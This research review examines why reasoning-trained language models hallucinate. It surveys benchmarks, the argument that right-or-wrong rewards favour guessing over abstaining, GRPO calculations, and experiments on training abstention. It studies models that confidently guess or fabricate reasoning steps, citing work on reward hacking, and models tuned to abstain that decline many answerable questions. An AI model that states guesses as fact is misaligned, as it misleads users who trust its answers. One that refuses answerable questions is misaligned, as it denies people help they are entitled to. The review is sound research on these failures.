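A test can avoid disputes over judges if a program holds the correct answer to every question. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests from three kinds of world: rooms on a grid, chess positions, and recorded command-line sessions. The researchers control the true state of each world, what the model is shown of it, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They define a hallucination broadly, as any claim that is false in that world, which includes miscalculated chess moves as well as invented objects.

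The grid world has 839 questions across 33 levels. The model reads a list of objects or a map drawn in text characters, then answers questions in a fixed format, and a program grades the answers. Perceptual questions are about something in plain view. Causal questions require the model to work out what will happen next, such as which tiles a flood will leave passable. Some levels include a notice board that contradicts what the model has observed, and the model should trust the observation.

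Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking off and with thinking set to medium. The table shows the share of questions each model answered falsely.

| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, off → on | Opus 4.6, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, all | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |
| Grid world, perceptual | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Grid world, causal | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
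| Grid world, unanswerable or uncertain | 1.1% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Chess, all | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% |
| Chess, causal | 49.0% → 44.0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |

The overall rise in the grid world is half a point for both models, too small to distinguish from chance. It combines fewer errors on perceptual questions with more on causal ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a causal question requires open-ended simulation, and that a longer trace gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. If they are right, reasoning itself can produce hallucinations.

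The chess results count against a general version of this explanation. Causal questions in chess also require simulation, because the model must apply one or two moves and describe the resulting position. Thinking reduced errors on these questions slightly for both Claude models and from 43% to 1% for GPT-5.5. The problem may therefore be specific to worlds with unfamiliar rules or misleading notices. Opus 4.6 without thinking was also sensitive to written notices. On one level, it made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than with none (28.4%).

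On the command-line questions, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 also improved overall, but at three of its four reasoning settings it was worse at identifying unanswerable questions.

The large gains on chess and command-line tasks are weaker evidence of reduced fabrication than their size suggests. Liu and colleagues generally gave models 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 more for thinking. A model with thinking off had few tokens to work through a position, so many of its false answers were probably failed calculations. Being able to calculate a chess position doesn't make a model less likely to invent facts it lacks.

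### Closed-book questions with both modes

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, is a better test of that willingness. Jackson and colleagues give the model no documents or tools and tell it to reply with "JUST the answer", or to make clear that it doesn't know. A model with reasoning off therefore has to recall the fact almost immediately, while one with reasoning on can first consider several possible answers and how uncertain it is.

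The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not fully correct, so it can rise even when a model gives no more wrong answers. The next table uses Jackson and colleagues' results as of March 2026 and therefore adds wrong answers as a share of all 6,000 questions, calculated from the two published figures. GLM models are made by the Chinese company Z AI, and Kimi models by Moonshot AI.

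| Model, reasoning off → on | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.2% → 33.5% | 93.5% → 81.7% | 70.9% → 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 45.2% → 46.4% | 76.0% → 61.3% | 41.7% → 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (maximum effort) | 38.0% → 40.0% | 65.9% → 46.1% | 40.9% → 27.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 29.1% → 37.6% | 90.2% → 51.3% | 64.0% → 32.0% |
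| Qwen3.5-122B | 18.6% → 24.7% | 89.1% → 85.5% | 72.5% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.3% → 31.4% | 79.8% → 89.1% | 60.4% → 61.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.9% → 34.3% | 47.9% → 64.6% | 36.9% → 42.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.8% → 27.3% | 66.1% → 95.0% | 52.4% → 69.1% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% → 26.9% | 43.9% → 34.0% | 33.9% → 24.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for all nine models, but its effect on guessing varied. All four DeepSeek hybrids in the data had lower hallucination rates with reasoning on, as did six of the seven Claude models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate rose by 1.5 points, which is within sampling error. FlagEval's much smaller test of DeepSeek-V3.1 also suggested a lower rate with reasoning on.

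With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B's hallucination rate rose by nine points, mostly because the denominator shrank. The model got more questions right and left fewer unanswered or partly answered, while its share of wrong answers barely changed. GLM-4.6 did become less reliable with reasoning on: its share of correct answers rose by 6.5 points and its share of wrong answers by almost 17. In GLM-5, from the same developer, reasoning reduced wrong answers. A reasoning trace can evidently help a model detect a gap in its knowledge or help it settle on a guess, and the effect differs even within one model family.

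Increasing reasoning effort beyond a low or medium setting can raise a model's hallucination rate. GPT-5's rate was 86% at minimal effort, 76% at low, 80% at medium and 82% at high. GPT-5.2's rate was about 61% both without reasoning and at medium effort, but 80% at the highest setting.

The same data include the original DeepSeek pair, V3 and R1, which are separate models and not two modes of one. Their hallucination rates were nearly identical, at 89.4% for V3 and 89.5% for R1. R1 answered more questions correctly (30.7% against 25.4%) and gave fewer wrong answers overall (62.0% against 66.7%). On these questions, R1 guessed about as often as V3 when it lacked the answer, but V3's rate was already so high that R1's could not have been much higher. In the later pair, V3-0324 had a lower rate, 76.7%, and the reasoning model, R1-0528, guessed more often, with a rate of 84.0%.

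The newest results come from a revised question set, so they can't be compared with those from March. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings, from high to maximum, with accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79%. Judging by its net scores, which are correct answers minus wrong ones, the model answered about 12% or 13% of questions wrongly at each setting. The lowest hallucination rate on the page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting.

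### The training that both modes share

Switching reasoning off does not undo the training that taught a model to reason. If reinforcement learning raised a model's hallucination rate from 60% to 90% in both modes, comparing the modes would show no difference. Finding no difference therefore rules out the reasoning trace as the cause of a higher rate, but not the outcome reward used in training. The same is true if the rate is lower with reasoning on.

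With reasoning off, the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate for DeepSeek's models was 76.7% for V3-0324, 83.5% for V3.1 and 93.5% for V3.2, while accuracy stayed between 22% and 24%. V3.2 looks better with reasoning on partly because it guesses so often with reasoning off. The trend can't be attributed to outcome rewards, because DeepSeek changed more than its rewards between these releases and the original V3 was already at 89.4%. But it does show that changes to the shared weights can move the hallucination rate by more than the gap between the modes.

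Such shifts can also go the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a July update to DeepSeek V4 Flash cut its hallucination rate by 11 points to 84%. The model's size and its 37% accuracy did not change, so the drop came from less guessing rather than more knowledge.

Switching reasoning on and off may not fully isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. A developer can train the two modes on different examples, so turning reasoning on may also change the model's style or its readiness to abstain. For the two Claude 4.6 models, the rows with reasoning also use maximum effort, so two settings change at once.

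Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set a stricter standard for showing a trade-off. A single specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, with everything else matched. They found no comparison in 58 sources that met this standard, and they consider the question unresolved. GLM-4.6 is a possible candidate for such a comparison, but its AA-Omniscience results measure recall and guessing, not reasoning ability. For claims about training, Yu and colleagues require models that start from a common base and differ only in the training under test. Switching reasoning on and off in a finished model cannot meet that requirement.

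## What a right-or-wrong reward encourages in theory

In theory, an outcome reward gives a model nothing for admitting ignorance during training, so the best policy on questions with an answer key is always to guess. This could explain some false answers from memory, but it does not easily explain why R1 added true facts to news summaries.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. Abstaining is then worth 0, and answering is worth on average:

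p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A right-or-wrong reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The grader accepts at least one response to each question, so some response has a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores 0.

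A penalty for errors changes the result. Kalai and colleagues propose setting a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the average value of answering for a model that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Value at p = 0.6 | Value at p = 0.8 |
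|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues aimed their argument at benchmarks rather than training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, and developers use such scores to choose between models. An outcome reward scores answers in the same way, so the same arithmetic applies. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, extends the argument to training in a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He argues that post-training encourages hallucination by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. He also calls the work "entirely theoretical".

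The later *Nature* version adds an experiment on how developers choose models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four reasoning models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a check against hallucination. For the check, a model answered each question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

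| Model, without → with the check | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's, but it lowered accuracy for all four. A developer who selected for accuracy would therefore reject the check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check raised the score at every penalty tested. These results support the claim about selection, but the experiment involved no training, so it cannot show that an outcome reward teaches a model to guess.

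### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, turns this incentive into changes to a model's weights. Suppose that of a model's eight responses to a question, one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. If the right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. If each wrong answer instead earns −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707. The table shows the resulting advantages.

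| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong (5) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstention (2) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Under the 1/0 reward, training discourages an abstention exactly as much as an error. The pressure to guess comes from the one right answer, which brings the total advantage of the six attempts to +0.76, compared with −0.76 for the two abstentions. The training step therefore favours attempting an answer, even though five of the six attempts failed. With the penalty, the totals are −1.41 for attempts and +1.41 for abstentions, so the step favours abstaining.

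A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and only one attempt in six was right, so abstaining was the better choice. If four of the six had been right, each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.30 under the same penalty. The penalty therefore rewards abstaining only on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

The 1/0 reward has no effect when every response fails, because the eight rewards are then identical and no response has an advantage over another. On a question the model never gets right, the reward therefore does not discourage abstaining, and any tendency to avoid abstaining there must spread from questions the model sometimes gets right. With the penalty, the model would still learn from a group of six errors and two abstentions, because each abstention would have an advantage of +1.73.

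GRPO also can't directly discourage abstentions that the model never writes. A model working on a competition problem, for example, may rarely answer "I don't know." The scoring rule creates an incentive to guess, but the effect of that incentive on R1 would have depended on how often the model abstained during training.

### Objections to the guessing argument

The incentive applies to chat models too. V3 was also trained with outcome rewards, and developers compare chat models on many of the same benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues open their paper with an example in which they asked V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. In another example, V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while R1 counted letters reliably. The incentive can explain a gap between a reasoning model and a chat model built on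 the same base only if it acted more strongly on the reasoning model.

Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining can't explain a difference in hallucination rates either, because two models built on the same base start with the same gaps in their knowledge. They show that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will make errors on facts with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

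The derivation also doesn't establish how strong the incentive is compared with everything else in post-training. A model could learn to guess on exam questions and abstain in conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, although accuracy is still usually the main score reported.

The formula also assumes that the model can estimate p, its chance of being right, accurately. In the SimpleQA experiment, models abstained more when the prompt stated a heavier penalty. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A model that overestimates p will keep guessing when abstaining would score better. This is one reason some researchers reward models for stating their confidence accurately.

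A more basic objection is that some hallucinations are not caused by missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Credit for abstaining might not prevent such errors, because a model that follows a familiar association may not be uncertain about its answer.

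Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, question whether changing the size of a reward is enough. They treat a model as an agent that interprets feedback through a limited set of beliefs about the world. If none of those beliefs is accurate, the agent can settle on a bad behaviour that its experience appears to justify. On this view, safe behaviour depends on the agent's prior beliefs and doesn't improve smoothly as the reward changes. This is a serious objection to relying on penalties alone, but it doesn't refute the GRPO calculation, because GRPO adjusts weights directly from scores without modelling where they come from.

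Commercial pressure could also keep models guessing even if benchmarks change. In an essay on the 2025 paper, the academic Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question and that checking how certain a model is takes more computation. Both pressures apply equally to chat and reasoning models, so they give no reason to expect one type to hallucinate more than the other.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

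Li and Ng go beyond the guessing argument with three theorems about training on a reward of 1 or 0. They conclude that such training causes hallucination through noisy updates, forced randomness and convergence on wrong answers. Each theorem identifies a real difficulty in training, but none shows that the reward makes a model more likely to state falsehoods.

The theorem on noise concerns the policy gradient, an estimate of how the weights should change to raise the expected reward. Li and Ng calculate that its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that a sampled response is right, and state that the variance is extremely high when p is small. But p(1 − p) is itself small when p is small. It is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The quantity that grows is the variance relative to the squared mean:

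p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

This ratio is 99 at p = 0.01 and 1 at p = 0.5. Li and Ng do refer to variance relative to the mean in their proof, so the theorem supports the narrower claim that when right answers are rare, most samples leave the model unchanged and an occasional one causes a comparatively large change.

That calculation is for a simpler method that doesn't compare responses within a group, but GRPO has a similar problem. At p = 0.01, about 85% of groups of sixteen responses would contain no right answer and so have no effect. Such noise can make training slow or unstable, but it doesn't favour a false statement over an honest "I don't know".

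The theorem on randomness uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Li and Ng argue that a model must hold its entropy above some minimum to keep finding right answers, and that this increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof assumes that the model gives every unexplored response at least a small probability, which implies that entropy stays above zero. This assumption is a condition for thorough exploration, but a 1/0 reward does not enforce it.

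Reports of entropy collapse, in which reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, suggest that training often does the opposite. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), lists the related problem of diversity collapse among the limitations of such training. Li and Ng's main text has no entropy measurements to show that their models behave differently.

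The remaining theorem is about a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It never samples a right one, so it never earns a reward, and training has no signal to correct it. The same thing happens in the GRPO example when every response fails. But the proof starts with a model that is already certain and wrong, so it explains why an error can survive training but not how training could create one. If the error was already in the base model, the chat model built on it may well have it too.

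The SimpleQA experiment suggests that most wrong answers from current reasoning models are not fixed in this way but change from one attempt to the next, as V3's birthday guesses did. The consistency check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models, and it would not have removed wrong answers that a model repeated every time.

A 1/0 reward can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning trace. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in the eight-response example an invented step would receive +2.65 if the final answer happened to be right. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that outcome rewards in general encourage models to guess and to fabricate reasoning, because they score the answer and ignore the steps. The direct effect would be on the trace, and a summary would be affected only if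 the habit carried over into the final text.

To address this, Li and Ng propose factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), which uses HHEM to check each sentence of the trace against supplied evidence. FSPO adds the average verdict to the outcome reward. It also reverses the sign of the advantage for supported sentences in failed responses and for contradicted sentences in successful ones. After this training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

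### Whether the incentive can reach a summary

A model summarising an article is given the text, so it seldom has a good reason to abstain. A habit of guessing learned from mathematics and code would have to transfer to a task with almost nothing to guess before it could affect the summary.

The closest equivalent to abstaining is leaving out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for such omissions, so a model trained under it might learn to include details it is unsure of. This version of the argument suits long answers from memory, where a model has to choose which facts to state. R1 and QwQ-32B had lower factual precision than their chat siblings on such answers. But the theory is crude for them because it treats a biography with one false claim the same as a biography with twenty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of hallucination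 would be more natural.

The omission argument does not fit R1's typical addition to a summary. If R1 was 99% sure that *Weekly Idol* was a South Korean programme, including that detail would earn an expected 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = +0.90 points, even with a 9-point penalty for a false statement. Only a penalty for unsupported statements would discourage R1 from adding it. The guessing argument could apply only to R1's non-benign hallucinations, and Vectara's annotators found those about as often in V3's summaries as in R1's.

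A better test of whether a model guesses when given a text is to ask it for something the text doesn't contain, because the right response is then to decline to answer. If the guessing argument is right, R1 should decline less often than V3, but in the small experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* the two declined about equally often.

Familiar associations are a more natural explanation for unsupported details. Hu and colleagues argue that an association common in the pretraining text can override what a prompt supports. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. Similarly, a programme's title could lead a model to supply its nationality. However, their theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of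 the competing associations, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains a whole article. R1 and V3 also learned their associations from the same pretraining text, so these associations could explain the gap only if post-training changed how readily each model acts on them.

### Rival accounts of the gap

Outcome rewards could cause the gap by teaching a model to answer whatever it is asked. The gap could also come from weaker instruction following after training on a narrow range of tasks, from a learned habit of adding helpful detail, or from the loss of chat tuning, the part of post-training that prepares a model for ordinary conversation. Each of these four causes would produce a different pattern.

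| Account | Extra statements in summaries | Questions with no answer | Change that should close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of always answering | Many false, because the model is guessing | Fewer abstentions than the chat sibling | A reward that ranks abstentions above errors |
| Weaker instruction following | True and false, along with other broken instructions | Fewer abstentions when the prompt asks for them | More varied instruction training |
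| Style of adding helpful detail | Mostly true and relevant | Little difference | Examples and preference scores that favour keeping to the source |
| Lost chat tuning | Like those of a model without chat tuning | Like those of a model without chat tuning | The chat sibling's tuning, with outcome rewards unchanged |

A habit of always answering should be clearest on questions the model can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, however, V3 already guessed so often that R1 could not guess much more often, and only the later pair, V3-0324 and R1-0528, showed a gap. Training experiments that measure abstention before and after reinforcement learning test for this habit more directly.

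If weaker instruction following were the cause, a reasoning model should also break instructions unrelated to facts, such as limits on length or format. R1 followed Vectara's request for concision at least as well as V3 while breaking the rule against outside material, which is some evidence against a general decline in instruction following. A better test would be to ask both models for summaries with a fixed number of sentences and no outside facts, and to score the two requirements separately.

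The helpful-detail account best fits what people found in R1's summaries. It also explains why QwQ-32B hallucinated more than its chat counterpart in summaries but not in answers to questions about a passage, where there is less room for background. The same style could do more harm in a long answer from memory, because a model that keeps adding details will eventually reach facts it doesn't know well. The style probably comes from the imitation examples and preference scores. Wang and colleagues note that preference training can reward superficial features that people tend to approve of, such as an authoritative tone. A distilled model could pick up the style without reinforcement learning, by copying responses that contain it.

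Loss of chat tuning is plausible for the Qwen pair, because the chat model's preference training penalized statements that the given data didn't support, and QwQ-32B may not have had the same training. R1 didn't exactly lose chat tuning, because it never had V3's and received some of its own.

Li and Ng's results provide a small test of this account. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 38.2% on TruthfulQA, 48.0% on HaluEval and 39.5% on HalluQA, slightly to moderately better than its chat version on all three. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored far lower than either. If chat tuning kept these scores up, the base model should have scored lower than the chat model. The distilled model has a different base and may have given unusable answers, which complicates the comparison, but missing chat tuning alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

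## Training experiments that isolate the effect of the reward

If outcome rewards teach a model to answer whatever it is asked, training on them should make it abstain less. Comparing V3 with R1 doesn't test this properly, because they differ in too many other ways. Researchers can instead measure one model before and after a single stage of training. That stage must be reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of the reward, but some of the largest reported losses of abstention come from distillation.

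### Outcome rewards on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, applied reinforcement learning to four small models: two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They added no imitation training first, so any change came from reinforcement learning.

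Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so there were likely some abstentions for the reward to discourage.

Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). GRPO compares several responses to the same question, whereas PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces responses whose reward exceeds the prediction. If the network predicts 0.4 for a problem, a right answer has an advantage of +0.6, while a wrong answer and an abstention each have −0.4, ignoring a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

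Shi and colleagues measured abstention on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP supplied 600 math word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, and SelfAware supplied 1,032 factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. SUM consisted of 246 competition problems that a language model had made unanswerable and people had checked. They counted a response as an abstention only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know".

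After training, all four models abstained less on all three sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%, and the margin of error on that drop is about 4 points. Eight of the twelve rates after training were 0% or 1%, and only one was above 10%.

This is the most direct evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to answer when it should abstain. But the models' abstention rates, averaged over the three sets, started at only about 0% to 20%, so they could not fall far.

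Those low starting rates also depend on the test. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 71% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the same model's rate on SelfAware before training can't have been much above 30%, given its 30% on UMWP and its low average. The two teams used different prompts. Exact matching may also have failed to count responses that used different wording to explain what was missing, so the true rates may have been higher both before and after training.

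### Adding problems that have no answer

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had created these by rewriting DeepScaleR problems to remove a condition or make one vague. In one problem, "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" became a set of "some positive integers". On the unanswerable problems, "I don't know" received a reward of 1 and any other answer received 0.

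| Abstention after training, without → with unanswerable problems | UMWP | SUM | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Both runs used an outcome reward and differed only in that abstaining was sometimes the correct answer in the second. The loss of abstention therefore came from rewarding correctness on problems that always had an answer, not from outcome rewards in general. Replacing only 1% of the training set with unanswerable problems was not enough to raise abstention much in any of the four models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30%.

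Adding unanswerable problems to the training data reduced accuracy on ordinary mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. It lost 4 points on Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems, and 7 points on a competition set with only 40 problems, but its accuracy on MATH-500 did not change. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

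Faulty training data may explain part of this downside. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewritten problems and judged about 87% of them properly unanswerable. In some of the other cases, training would have rewarded a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

The rise on SelfAware is harder to interpret than the rise on the mathematical sets. A model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognise them, or it may now abstain on factual questions in general. SelfAware contains 2,337 answerable questions that could distinguish these possibilities, but Shi and colleagues scored only the unanswerable ones. They tested answerable questions only in mathematics and some physics, so they did not check whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions.

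Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 examples that included justified abstentions, then applied GRPO on problems of which about 30% were unanswerable. Their test set has roughly 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and other fields. The share of wrong answers in the table is calculated from the other two figures for answerable questions.

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
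|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Without unanswerable training data | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

When Liang and colleagues left out the unanswerable training data, the model almost stopped abstaining, whether or not the question had an answer. This agrees with the result of Shi and colleagues, although Liang and colleagues used a reward that was harsher on abstention, giving −1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer on answerable problems. The drop in abstention may also reflect a change in the imitation stage, if the team removed the unanswerable examples from that stage too.

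Per 100 answerable questions, the fully trained model gave about ten fewer right answers and about ten fewer wrong ones than the model trained without unanswerable data. With no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. Liang and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in their final model because it gave a better overall balance.

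Liang and colleagues also raised the starting model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without training, by putting five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable. A low abstention rate can therefore result from how a question is presented, as well as from a model's inability to recognise that the question has no answer.

An independent test suggests that training a model to abstain often makes it more cautious without making it much better at recognising what it doesn't know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable ones concern features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, and the models could search only earlier pages. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable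 questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a larger Trust-Align model and in Abstain-R1. All three models abstained more on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and none clearly improved on the best balance ordinary models had reached. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions, such as the 99% on SelfAware, is therefore not enough on its own to show success.

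### Distillation and reinforcement learning in AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention, covers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with false premises, missing information or no agreed answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. An LLM judge decided whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Responses that asked for clarification or pointed out the problem counted as abstaining, even without an exact "I don't know".

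Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, meaning a mean drop of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
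| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1.1-32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Each reasoning model was made by training the exact chat model in its pair on text from a reasoning model. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of distillation, but not about the effect of outcome rewards. Distillation alone was enough to remove a large share of abstentions.

Outcome rewards may still have contributed through the training text. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions for R1's reasoning examples, so these examples would repeatedly show long reasoning ending in a definite answer. Training on text selected for correctness could teach a distilled model the same habit as rewarding correctness, without any reinforcement learning in that model.

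The test procedure may have added to the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 4,000 tokens to think, then ended the trace and inserted a cue for the final answer. The chat models did not receive this cue, which could encourage a model to commit to an answer.

The Tülu 3 series, based on Llama 3.1, can be used to test the effect of reinforcement learning itself because its developer released a version after each stage of training. The stages were imitation, direct preference optimisation, and then PPO with outcome rewards on mathematics and on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

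| Latest stage completed | 8B: abstention | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Imitation | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Outcome rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Outcome rewards lowered abstention by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, and a decline is consistent with the guessing argument. But the distilled pairs lost far more, 20 and 28 points. Each model gave only one response per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and the judge was wrong about one time in eight, so the evidence for a real decline is weak.

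Several differences could explain why abstention dropped so much more in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Their models trained only on mathematics, with an explicit invitation to abstain, and their scoring recognised only one phrase as an abstention. Tülu's reward also covered instruction-following, and its reinforcement learning came after preference training that had raised abstention. The strength of the training may also have differed. Together, the two studies show that an outcome reward can leave abstention almost unchanged or nearly eliminate it.

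Tülu's earlier training stages also complicate the comparison. Its imitation data included training examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in AbstentionBench, and this may have raised its score. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model came to abstain much less often on questions with missing context during imitation training, before it received any outcome reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the imitation data contained too few such questions.

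### More reasoning and fewer abstentions

A trained model's abstention rate can also depend on how long it reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on mathematics and science questions improved, but abstention fell on UMWP and did not improve on questions made from GSM8K. R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed a similar pattern on two of the four sets. On the other two, it often finished within 512 tokens, so raising the limit had little effect.

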